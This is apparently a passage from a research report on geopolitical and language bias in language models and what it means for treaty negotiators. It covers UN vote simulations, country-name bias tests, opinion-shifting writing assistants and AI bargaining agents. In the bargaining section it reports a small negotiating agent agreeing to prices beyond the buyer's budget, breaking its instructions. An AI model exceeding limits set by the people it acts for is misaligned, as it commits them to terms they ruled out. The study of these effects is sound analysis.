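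Guey and colleagues report that framing explained only 0.13% of the variation in scores. They designed the scoring to cancel the effect of wording, so this low figure does not show that wording hardly matters.

Language made a large difference. All 11 models were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Portuguese, the language of neither country, moved the scores by only 0.12 points in the same direction, so most of the shift seems specific to Mandarin. The most likely reason is that Chinese-language training text contains more of China's point of view. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes that rival governments' narratives spread through different languages and then enter training data. Guey and colleagues observed only the models' answers, so they can't confirm this explanation.

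Models don't always side with the country whose language the user writes in. Mistral's small model became more favourable to France when questioned in French, but Bladon and Bent found that two Chinese models became less favourable to China when questioned in Chinese. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) compares English and Turkish in simulated international crises. Llama 4 was much more coercive in Turkish than in English, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less coercive, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

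A broader test, *Clash of Languages* (2026), had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in models' neutral positions, and the choice of model for 12%. But 88% of the total variation was between answers by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. If the remaining 12% is the systematic part, language explains about 7% of the total (0.62 × 0.12). A delegate may therefore change the answer more by rewording an English question than by translating it into French.

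### Naming a country and changing the language

Users can reveal where they are from by saying so or by the language they write in. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the two separately. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from imagined users in ten countries. Some of these users added a sentence such as "I am from India." The paper lists nine languages, although its abstract gives the number as seven. Two other models rated the 840 answers on a scale from 1 (puts family and community first) to 5 (puts the individual first).

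The table shows averages across the three models. For comparison, the American version, in English with no country named, scored 4.23.

| Country and language | Own language, country not named | Own language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Nigeria, English | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
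| Average of nine countries | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

Naming the country usually made the advice less individualist, though not in Portuguese. Once the user had named a country, the language made almost no difference on average (3.74 against 3.71), partly because Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. The language effects are uncertain because a standard correction for testing three models requires a *p*-value below about 0.017. Claude's result (0.017) is borderline, and Gemini's (0.034) does not meet the threshold.

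The study's main claim is that the advice was too individualist for most countries. Jeripity Venkata compared each score with an expected value from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than expected on average, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. It was less individualist than expected only for Japan.

These gaps depend heavily on how the study converted survey answers to the five-point scale. For example, it gives Mexico 5.00 on attitudes to authority and explains that the national average was at the end of the survey's scale, which would require practically every Mexican respondent to choose the same extreme answer. The scale more probably ranks countries against one another, in which case an expected value of 2 for Nigeria is not comparable with a rating of 2 for a piece of advice. The differences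 in the table don't have this problem, because they compare one piece of advice with another.

The study suggests that one sentence about the user's country can change a model's answer, and that a test in English with no country named would miss this. The study is about marriages and careers, so it can't show how models would explain a treaty to a Nigerian delegate.

### Who knows what to ask

Sensitivity to wording affects everyone, but some more than others. A delegate who has followed the impact assessment talks for years can ask which states wanted the expert committee to decide whether an activity goes ahead, and what they accepted in return. An official who took over the file last week is more likely to ask what the treaty says about impact assessment. The official will probably get a summary of the articles, which may not mention that there was a dispute. The bot's first answer on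 benefit-sharing had the same gap.

Developing countries change delegates more often, so they are likely to have more of these newcomers. This would put them at a disadvantage even if the model gave identical answers to identical questions. This disadvantage differs from bias in the model's answers, and a test that asks the model the same questions for everyone would not detect it. No study described here has compared the questions that experienced and new delegates ask.

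The gap may be narrower with current models than it was with the bot. A newcomer can ask what the main disputes are, who took which side, and what a specialist would want to know next, and most current chatbots can give a useful first answer. But the newcomer has to realise that this first summary may have left something out.

### Asking for one's own side

The same sensitivity can help a delegation. An official from Samoa who is preparing a speech can ask for the strongest case for Samoa's position. AI companies generally intend their models to comply with such requests. One of OpenAI's rules is that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Even the old bot listed developing countries' criticisms when asked for them.

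This is a good reply to the claim that chatbots can only repeat rich countries' views. It is weaker for a small state whose position is poorly documented, because the model may fill the gaps with arguments that would suit any developing country. The bot's criticisms of impact assessment, for example, named no country or bloc, and two of the three would apply to almost any environmental treaty.

A delegation that asks only for its own side's case may also be unprepared for the other side's. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that a search can make this worse by finding documents that share the question's slant. The Samoan official could also ask how the European Union would answer the speech, and would probably get a well-documented reply. A European official who asked how Samoa would answer might get a vaguer reply, which could leave the delegation less prepared for Samoa's arguments.

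## Whether models lean towards rich countries: tests on UN votes

Tests have given mixed results on whether models favour rich countries. One might expect them to, because rich countries probably produce most of the text that models learn from. In one large test, four models voted on UN General Assembly resolutions, and three of them supported most of the texts that the United States had opposed and China and Russia had supported. In tests based on Security Council votes and on countries' credibility, models have instead favoured Western states. The tests asked models to do different things, which helps explain the different results.

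### Voting on General Assembly resolutions

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave the four models the full text of 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. All the resolutions were contested, meaning that the participating countries did not all vote the same way. Chupilkin told the models to judge each text "based only on its substantive content", not to assume that they represented any country, and to answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

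The United States opposed 2,104 of the resolutions that China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) both supported. The table compares the models' support for these resolutions with their support for the rest. The last column is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Model | Support for all 5,555 | Support for the 2,104 | Support for the other 3,451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
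| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | 38.9% |

Three of these models come from American companies, but none of them votes like the American government. For example, all four supported one of the 2,104 texts that the United States opposed, a text on rural poverty that passed in 2024 by 129 votes to 52. It links poverty reduction to development aid and technology transfer, which the high seas treaty also covers. However, all four models were less likely to support the 2,104 texts than the others, by about 20 percentage points for Claude, so the figures don't show that models are more likely to support a text when the United States opposes it.

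The United States is also unrepresentative of rich countries in general. A 2020 resolution on the right to food passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. A model response supporting the resolution matched the votes of nearly every other rich country as well as those of the poor ones.

### What the agreement scores measure

Chupilkin used two methods to find out which countries the models voted most like. The simpler one, the S-score, counts support as 1, abstention as 0 and opposition as −1. If *m* is the model's vote, *c* is the country's vote and *N* is the number of resolutions on which both voted, the score is:

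S = 1 − Σ(*m* − *c*)² / 4*N*

Suppose a model and a country vote on ten resolutions and agree on seven. On two others, the model supports the text and the country abstains, so each adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the sum. On the last, the model supports the text and the country opposes it, which adds (1 − (−1))² = 4.

S = 1 − (2 + 4) / 40 = 0.85

Identical records would score 1, and completely opposite ones would score 0.

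A model could score as high as 0.85 without reading any of the texts. If the country supported all seven texts on which it and the model agreed, a model that answered "support" every time would score exactly 0.85. GPT-5 came close to always answering "support". Its best match was Timor-Leste, at 0.982 over 1,749 shared votes, but a hypothetical delegate who supported all 5,555 resolutions would match it slightly better, at 0.984.

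Timor-Leste was also the best match for Claude and Gemini, followed by Kiribati and Tuvalu. DeepSeek's closest matches were South Sudan, Palau and Micronesia, all below 0.74. Kiribati, Tuvalu, Palau and Micronesia belong to the same Pacific negotiating bloc in the high seas talks, but a model that votes like one member does not necessarily vote like the others.

The other method estimates an ideal point for each country and model, its position on a single line. Countries with similar voting patterns end up close together. Unlike the S-score, this method gives more weight to resolutions that consistently divide countries than to those almost everyone supports. Resolutions that recur in similar form each year link the sessions, so positions from different years are on the same scale.

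By this measure, from 2001 to 2025 all four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council (Britain, China, France and Russia). GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to Russia, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was closest to France. By the S-score, however, the three American models were closest to China, and DeepSeek was farthest from China rather than from the United States.

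On contested resolutions, the three models vote much like an average member of the UN. The average position on the line is zero, and Gemini (−0.03), GPT-5 (−0.17) and Claude (0.24) are all near it. They are closest to Russia only among the five countries compared, and Russia is also near the middle. The United States is more than two units away, at one end.

### Why support does not prove sympathy

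A resolution needs a majority to pass, and most members of the General Assembly are developing countries. A model that supports nearly everything the Assembly adopts will therefore agree with many of those countries, whatever the reason. Mexico supported 92.6% of the contested resolutions, Indonesia 91.4% and Brazil 87.5%. The test leaves out proposals that failed, so it can't show whether a model would support a developing country's demand that most governments rejected. The prompt may also have revealed the result, because it included each document's UN symbol, and the symbols of adopted resolutions contain "RES".

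Many resolutions combine aims that hardly anyone opposes with provisions that some governments strongly dislike. In 2024, for example, 50 countries voted against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which calls for the peaceful use of space but also welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia. All four models supported it. Chupilkin suggests that models may respond to the humanitarian and cooperative language of such texts, while governments also consider alliances and strategy. A model could therefore support a resolution without favouring the countries that proposed it. Post-training may also contribute, since Bladon and Bent found that it can change how a model judges countries, but this test can't separate the possible causes.

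The form of the question also affects the answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with five models, nine tasks and three languages, in which rewording questions as yes/no questions significantly changed the answers. The yes/no format doesn't push every model towards yes. DeepSeek opposed 44.8% of the resolutions, more than it supported, and nobody has explained why.

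Each model also voted only once on each resolution, in response to a single English prompt. Earlier tests showed that changing the language or wording can considerably shift a model's judgement of countries. A stronger test would pair each resolution with a reversed version, as Guey and colleagues did with their statements.

### Correcting for models that usually say yes

Some agreement with developing countries remains after a correction for chance. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,602 General Assembly roll calls from 1946 to 2012. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. It compares the share of votes that match (*p*ₒ) with the share that would match by chance (*p*ₑ), given how often each side votes yes, no and abstain:

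κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the ten-vote example, the model that always says "support" matches the country on seven votes out of ten. But the country supports 70% of the texts, so a model that always says yes would be expected to match it 70% of the time anyway:

κ = (0.7 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0

The same ten votes therefore score 0.85 by one measure and zero by the other.

All four models had relatively high kappa values with delegations from Latin America and from West and Central Africa. The United States ranked 181st out of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. These results partly support Chupilkin's, and a habit of saying yes can't easily explain them. But the agreement was weak, and even Gemini's best matches mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other three models agreed slightly with the United States and disagreed with China.

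The two experiments differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues told the models to represent an unnamed country and gave them a description of each resolution from a dataset of UN votes, not the full text. They estimate that DeepSeek matched a delegate's vote about 66% of the time. It probably could not have matched that many votes if it had supported as few resolutions as it did in Chupilkin's experiment. A different prompt or model version may have turned many of its no votes into yes votes.

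### Predicting how a government will vote

A delegate may want to know how another government will vote, as well as whether a text deserves support. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) asked four models to vote as the representative of a named country on 66 drafts that the Security Council had failed to adopt, and compared the answers with the real votes.

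A country's score rises by 1 when the model predicts a vote in favour of a draft that the country voted against, and falls by 1 when the model makes the opposite mistake. Confusing an abstention with either of the other votes changes the score by 0.5. A positive total means the model overestimated the country's support for the drafts. The table gives the average score per draft across the four models, calculated from the paper's totals. The ten elected members in the study, five of which appear in the table, served on the Council for only some of the votes.

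| Country | Drafts | Average score per draft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | +0.32 |
| United Kingdom | 66 | +0.28 |
| France | 66 | +0.25 |
| Ghana | 19 | +0.18 |
| Japan | 31 | +0.16 |
| Brazil | 19 | +0.12 |
| Gabon | 19 | +0.09 |
| Mozambique | 20 | +0.07 |
| China | 66 | −0.04 |
| Russia | 66 | −0.12 |

The three Western powers look much more cooperative in the models' predictions than they were in the Council. Part of the difference may come from a tendency to predict yes votes for everyone. A model that always predicted yes would give a positive score to any country that had sometimes abstained or voted no. Three of the four models did give China a positive total, and 38 of the 40 totals for elected members were positive.

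That can't explain everything, because GPT-4o mini predicted far more opposition from China and Russia than they had shown, giving each a total of −30. Without this model, China's average would be +0.10 and Russia's would be close to zero. The contrast between the Western powers and these two countries is therefore partly due to one small model.

The African countries' scores give no sign that models make poorer governments look obstructive. But Ghana, Gabon and Mozambique did not vote against any of these drafts. Models could exaggerate these countries' support only by changing an abstention to a yes, so their scores are not fully comparable with those of countries that used the veto.

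High accuracy can also be misleading when nearly all the votes are the same. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 17,430 Security Council votes from 1994 to 2024. Only 16 were against a draft and 391 were abstentions, so a program that always predicted yes would be right almost 98% of the time. The team therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of vote equal weight. GPT-4o scored 0.82 out of 1, a good result for a model from 2024, but there were so few votes against that a handful of cases could change the score. An overall score also doesn't show whether a model predicts Ghana's votes as well as France's.

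### Judging a country by its name

The clearest evidence of a lean towards rich countries comes from an experiment in which only the country's name changes. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used a language model to help write roughly 1,000 sentences for each task, then put different countries' names into each sentence. In one sentence, a country publishes an ambitious plan, but its funding claims collapse when its partners try to verify them. The right label is "not credible", whether the sentence names Sweden or Algeria.

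The team ran this test on 16 open models, which anyone can download. The models gave Western industrialised countries better labels than the Global South for diplomatic credibility, respect for international law, resilience in humanitarian crises and general tone. The richest countries had positive scores on every task and the poorest had negative ones, with the widest gap on resilience. Prompting in Chinese or Russian reduced the differences but did not reverse them.

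The size of the effect is harder to judge. Each score shows how far a country is from the average for the same sentence, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the countries differ from one another). The Western average was +0.28 and the Global South's was −0.05. Suppose that for one sentence, the average country scores 0.60 on a model's credibility scale, the standard deviation is 0.05 and Sweden scores 0.63:

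(0.63 − 0.60) / 0.05 = 0.6

That is close to Sweden's overall result in the study (+0.62), but in this example the underlying difference is only 0.03. The scores are good evidence that models rank countries in a consistent order, but they don't measure how often a model would label Algeria wrongly and Sweden correctly.

Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect world knowledge. A model trained on text about the war in Syria may be less likely to judge the country resilient. But in this test the sentence already contains the evidence, so the country's reputation should not change the answer. The risk for a delegate is that a model might treat the same unproven promise as more believable from Denmark than from Chad. The study doesn't show that this happens in longer answers, because the models only chose labels.

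The lean can reverse on a different task. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the South, mainly when that person came from a low-income country. Two small open models tended to choose the person from the North. When the models considered one request at a time in a pilot, they approved every request from both regions, so the preference appeared only when they had to turn someone down.

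The evidence is too limited to conclude that large commercial models, the kind most delegates use, favour poorer countries and that only small open models favour richer ones. AlDahoul and colleagues point out that the large and small models they tested also differ in training, so size may not be the cause. Among the open models in the credibility test, the larger ones had stronger biases than the smaller ones.

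The developer's nationality does not reliably predict which way a model leans either. *PowerBench* (2026) tests 24 models on requests that would shift power from one country to another, and finds that American and Chinese models lean the same way. Bladon and Bent found a link with the developer's region in six of seven models, but their sample was much smaller and their task was different.

### Four tasks and their baselines

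A model may lean in different directions when it endorses a principle, predicts a vote, judges credibility or reports objections. The same model could endorse a resolution on technology transfer, wrongly predict that France will vote for it, rate an African government's promise to carry it out as not credible, and leave out a Pacific island's objection to one paragraph. A finding that GPT-5's votes match Timor-Leste's therefore doesn't show that it would describe Timor-Leste's position accurately.

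To call any of these answers biased, one needs an idea of what an unbiased answer would be.

| Task | Possible baseline | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a text | None that all governments would accept | Every answer takes a position |
| Predicting a vote | The real vote, with similar accuracy for all countries | Some countries rarely vote no |
| Judging credibility from given facts | The same answer whichever country the text names | Real questions seldom contain all the facts |
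| Reporting objections | The country's own statements | Some objections are not in writing |

Choi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of bias: departure from the world as it is, and departure from an ideal world in which everyone receives equal treatment. They choose the first for international relations because governments do behave differently. This works well for votes, since predicting the same vote for every country would treat them equally but be useless as a prediction.

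The method works less well where no official record settles the question. The team built a baseline from votes on the rejected drafts to judge how models rank the five permanent members on subjects such as human rights. This baseline puts China first on human rights and the United States last, so a model that ranks China lower counts as biased against China. Many governments and human rights groups would disagree with this ranking, and others would disagree with any alternative.

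In another test, Choi and colleagues took resolutions that the Security Council had adopted, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which permanent member was most likely to have cast it. Mistral's model named Russia about 89% of the time. Because no one had vetoed these resolutions, the team counts any answer as bias against the country named. But the question asks the model to name a country, so any model that answers it will be counted as biased. A fairer baseline might be how often each country has used its veto in the past, and by that measure it could be reasonable to name Russia often.

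When a model predicts what countries think or do, it is useful to also measure whether it is equally accurate for each country. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models predict how people in 59 countries would answer questions about their values. The predictions were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries. To measure the inequality, the team divided the standard deviation of accuracy across countries by its average. If a model is 90% accurate for one country and 70% for another, the average is 80%, the standard deviation is 10 points and the result is 0.125. A model that is 60% accurate for both would score zero, meaning perfect equality, despite being less accurate for each country, so the team also reports average accuracy.

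Reporting objections is the most useful task for many delegates, but it is also the task with the least evidence. In the closest test, Liang and colleagues gave models a resolution, the votes and any earlier speeches, and asked them to write a particular country's statement. The best models scored 0.62 out of a maximum of 1 for similarity in meaning to the real statements. A speech with the right subject and a diplomatic tone could score fairly well even if it omitted the country's main complaint.

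### Bias or positionality

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the idea of an unbiased answer. *From Bias to Positionality* argues that calling something biased always implies a standard to compare it with. A law or a benchmark can supply that standard when a system makes decisions, but usually nothing does when a model answers open questions in a conversation. The researchers prefer to ask about the model's positionality, the particular perspective its answers reflect. This depends on its training texts, the people who rated its answers, its hidden instructions and the conversation itself.

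The idea suits questions on which governments disagree about values. No answer to "Is the high seas treaty fair to developing countries?" can be neutral between a government that thinks so and one that doesn't. A ministry that builds a treaty tool could state openly whose interests it has instructed the tool to serve. Users would then know to look elsewhere for the opposing case.

Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss two objections to their proposal. Feminist scholars developed the concept to explain why people with little power are not believed, so it may seem wrong to apply it to the products of large companies. A model also has no life experience and can't be held responsible for its views in the way a person can. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that the concept is still useful for challenging the undeserved trust people place in an apparently neutral machine.

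A more practical objection is that declaring a position doesn't excuse poor information. If a tool explains rich countries' proposals more fully than poor countries', "bias" is still the right word, because users asked for the same thing in both cases and that request sets an obvious standard for comparison. "Positionality" is more helpful when people disagree about what the standard should be.

### Rival wordings and consensus

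In the General Assembly tests, a model judges a finished text, but treaty negotiators spend most of their time choosing between versions of one. In the dispute over the high seas treaty's principles, a model that usually supports worthy aims might approve a list of principles that included common heritage, the freedoms of the high seas, or both. Its approval of the final treaty would not show which version it would recommend to a delegation from Samoa.

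Small differences in wording can also matter more than the general principle. "Shall share" and "may share" both sound like support for benefit-sharing, but only "shall share" creates a duty. A test built for treaty text would have to check whether a model detects such differences, and whether it explains them as well when a developing country proposed the stronger version as when a rich country did.

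Voting records are even less useful for testing models when states decide by consensus. Governments adopted the BBNJ Agreement without a vote, so there are no yes and no votes to compare with a model's answers. Chupilkin's collection contains only recorded votes, so it also leaves out resolutions that the Assembly adopted without one. A country that joins a consensus may like the whole text, or it may have accepted a weak article on payments in return for money to train its scientists. To advise that country's delegates, a model would need to know what they gave up and what they received for it.

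## How a skewed answer can weaken a negotiating position

A chatbot's omission can affect a treaty only if a delegate accepts the answer and leaves the missing point out of a brief or statement, and nobody else raises it before the text is final. No published study appears to follow this whole process or to trace a change in any treaty text to a chatbot. There is good evidence for some of the steps, but most of it comes from experiments with members of the public.

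### An invented case

Suppose the parties to the high seas treaty are choosing between two ways to share money from marine genetic resources. Under one proposal, companies would pay 1% of their sales once a product reached the market. Under the other, developed countries would pay a yearly fee based on how much genetic material their laboratories and companies use. A Pacific bloc prefers the fee because very few marine discoveries become products, so a share of sales might bring in nothing for years. The bloc explained this in one short statement two years ago.

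An official from one of the bloc's members has just taken over the issue and asks a chatbot to explain the options. The answer describes both proposals correctly and gives industry's reasons for preferring the sales share, but omits the Pacific objection. The official notices nothing wrong and drafts a statement welcoming the sales share. The colleague who knew the bloc's reasons has moved to another ministry, and the bloc's other members are in a parallel meeting, so no one corrects the statement. The chair notes broad support, and the parties adopt the sales share.

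Some invented figures show what the official missed. Suppose the fee would raise $1 million a year from the start, while the sales share would depend on a single product that reaches the market after ten years and then sells for $50 million a year. Over 20 years, the two proposals would raise:

fee: 20 × $1 million = $20 million

sales share: 10 × 1% × $50 million = $5 million

If the product's annual sales were $1 billion, the sales share would raise $100 million and be a much better choice. A well-informed official could reasonably prefer it, but the official in this case chose it without knowing that it was a gamble.

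| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The answer omits an objection | Examples from the treaty bot, but no count of how often this happens |
| The official does not notice | Experiments with the public on other subjects |
| The statement leaves the objection out | Writing experiments, none with diplomats |
| Nobody corrects the statement | No direct study |
| The parties adopt a worse text | No direct study |

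### Why the official may not notice

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one should have checked or rejected it. Ziegler and colleagues collect several reasons to expect it among diplomats. People are less likely to check an answer that fits what they already believe. Good first impressions of a chatbot increase trust, and so do its explanations, even when they are bogus.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because they give the reader nothing to disagree with. An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests why. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials when the system's answer differed from theirs, but in only 0.3% when it matched. A plausible but incomplete answer about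 a treaty is closer to the second case, since nothing in it prompts the official to think again.

The participants had also made their own judgement first. An official new to a subject may have no view of it before reading the chatbot's answer, which probably makes over-reliance more likely. The effect may also last after the official stops using the chatbot. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who used a biased system for a simulated medical diagnosis went on to make the same kind of errors without it.

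### Writing with a biased assistant

Biased suggestions can change what people write and, to a lesser extent, what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. Two other groups received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

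People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The figure comes from a logistic regression, so "twice as likely" probably means twice the odds. In the unaided group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good, and doubling the odds would raise this to about 44%.

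The researchers also scored opinions from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good). Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5

The effect on people's own opinions, measured in a survey afterwards, was less than half as large (*d* of about 0.2). Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

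Haste explains part of the effect on the writing. The shift was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still 0.20 points among those who took four to six minutes. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), found similar results in two experiments with 2,582 people in all. In the first, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. About 30% of the assisted group accepted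 none of the suggestions, but Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about one of four subjects, such as the death penalty or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion shifted. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. A general notice that a chatbot may be biased is therefore unlikely to protect a delegate. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the changes in opinion may have faded.

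These studies concern arguments that an assistant pushes, whereas the official in the invented case ended up without an argument that the chatbot never mentioned. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) come closer to this problem of omission in *Reactive Writers*. They reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying each person's session. The more often an assistant raised a topic, the more people wrote about it, even in the words they typed themselves. People with an assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than those without one. One interviewee, whose assistant was critical of social media, recalled that "I started thinking less about the pros."

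Bhat and colleagues explain that writers began judging whether they agreed with the assistant's suggestions instead of working out what they themselves thought. They felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant offered. However, most of the statistical evidence is reused from the 2023 data.

Researchers deliberately made all these assistants one-sided. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the chosen side. A treaty chatbot that slightly underrepresents Pacific positions would presumably have a weaker effect. Delegates also write under instructions from their governments, while the participants gave personal opinions with little at stake. Those instructions protect a delegate less if the official who drafted them used the same chatbot.

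### Changes in tone and style

Ordinary assistants also change how a writer comes across. In a 2026 study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

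About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem more optimistic (by 9.6 points), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7). Such changes could make a small state's complaint about broken funding promises less forceful. Warning writers about them did not lead to more editing. The changes were about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked from notes or a rating, so a delegate who writes a complete draft first should see smaller changes.

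Some of the changes could help a small delegation. The AI versions made writers seem clearer, better informed and much more likely to be native English speakers. In a later study by Röttger and colleagues, the more the AI changed readers' impression of a writer, the more they trusted that writer and the more persuasive they found the text. An official who struggles with formal English might gladly accept a calmer tone to get these benefits.

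Writers from developing countries may have to give up more of their own style when they use a language model's suggestions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compares 60 Indians and 58 Americans who wrote about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and drafted an email asking for leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Suggestions made up 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

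The researchers converted the essays to vectors, as the treaty bot does with passages, and measured how similar they were. With AI suggestions, Indian essays moved closer to the Americans' unaided writing (*d* = 0.22). American essays moved towards the Indians' unaided writing by about half as much (*d* = 0.12). A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when the writers worked without AI and 83.5% when they used it. For the leave email, the closest of the four tasks to official writing, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

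The effects are small, and so is the sample. The main similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but only 118 people wrote them, so the tiny *p*-value overstates how certain the result is. Style is also different from a negotiating position. UN statements already follow a common formula, and an Indian delegate may not want to sound Indian when giving one.

The loss of detail is more worrying. Indians who described the festival of Diwali without AI often included its religious meaning and rituals, while those who used AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. An island state's statement written with AI could similarly keep a general sentence about vulnerability but lose the facts that distinguish its case.

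### When one side has a better model

A delegation can also lose ground because the other side has a better AI tool. The magazine UN Today says, without giving figures, that more and more delegations, particularly from developed countries, are giving their negotiators AI tools. The nearest experimental evidence comes from AI agents, programs that bargain with each other on behalf of people.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. They compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Sellers using a weaker model received 9.5% less on average, and those using the weakest, GPT-3.5, received 14% less. Buyers using a weaker model paid up to 2% more. The paper's table compares sale prices, although Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss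 as lost profit. Because sellers also have to cover the cost of the goods, their percentage loss of profit would be larger.

Weak models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Governments set somewhat similar limits for their delegates, and an agent that ignored them could accept a treaty article that its government had ruled out.

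In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods belonging to 69 employees in four versions of the same market. Two versions mixed a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.5) with a weaker one (Claude Haiku 4.5). For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12.

The employees did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference either. The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading things like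 ping-pong balls, and a ministry would presumably examine a treaty more closely. However, it would not have a second set of talks, held with a different model, to compare the results against.

The choice of model may matter more for the side that holds the goods or money than for the side that asks for them. When Zhu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer and changed the seller's model, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and changed the buyer's model. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) tests this more directly, with 15 agents and 1,049 games in which one agent asks for money and another tries to keep its $100. It concludes that the agent receiving the request decides the outcome.

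If treaty talks worked the same way, a better model would help countries being asked for money more than countries asking for it. But other countries also want developing countries' votes and consent.

Bargaining over a price also differs from treaty talks in that it involves two parties and a single price, so every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. The high seas treaty has 108 parties, who can trade a concession on payments for one on training and will meet again for decades. Diplomats also use models mainly as advisers, so a person can reject a bad suggestion before the other side hears it.

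Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested bargaining over several issues at once in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, which is closer to a treaty negotiation. Their agents could work out what the other side valued, but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If a chatbot's advice has the same weakness, it would favour whoever writes the first draft.

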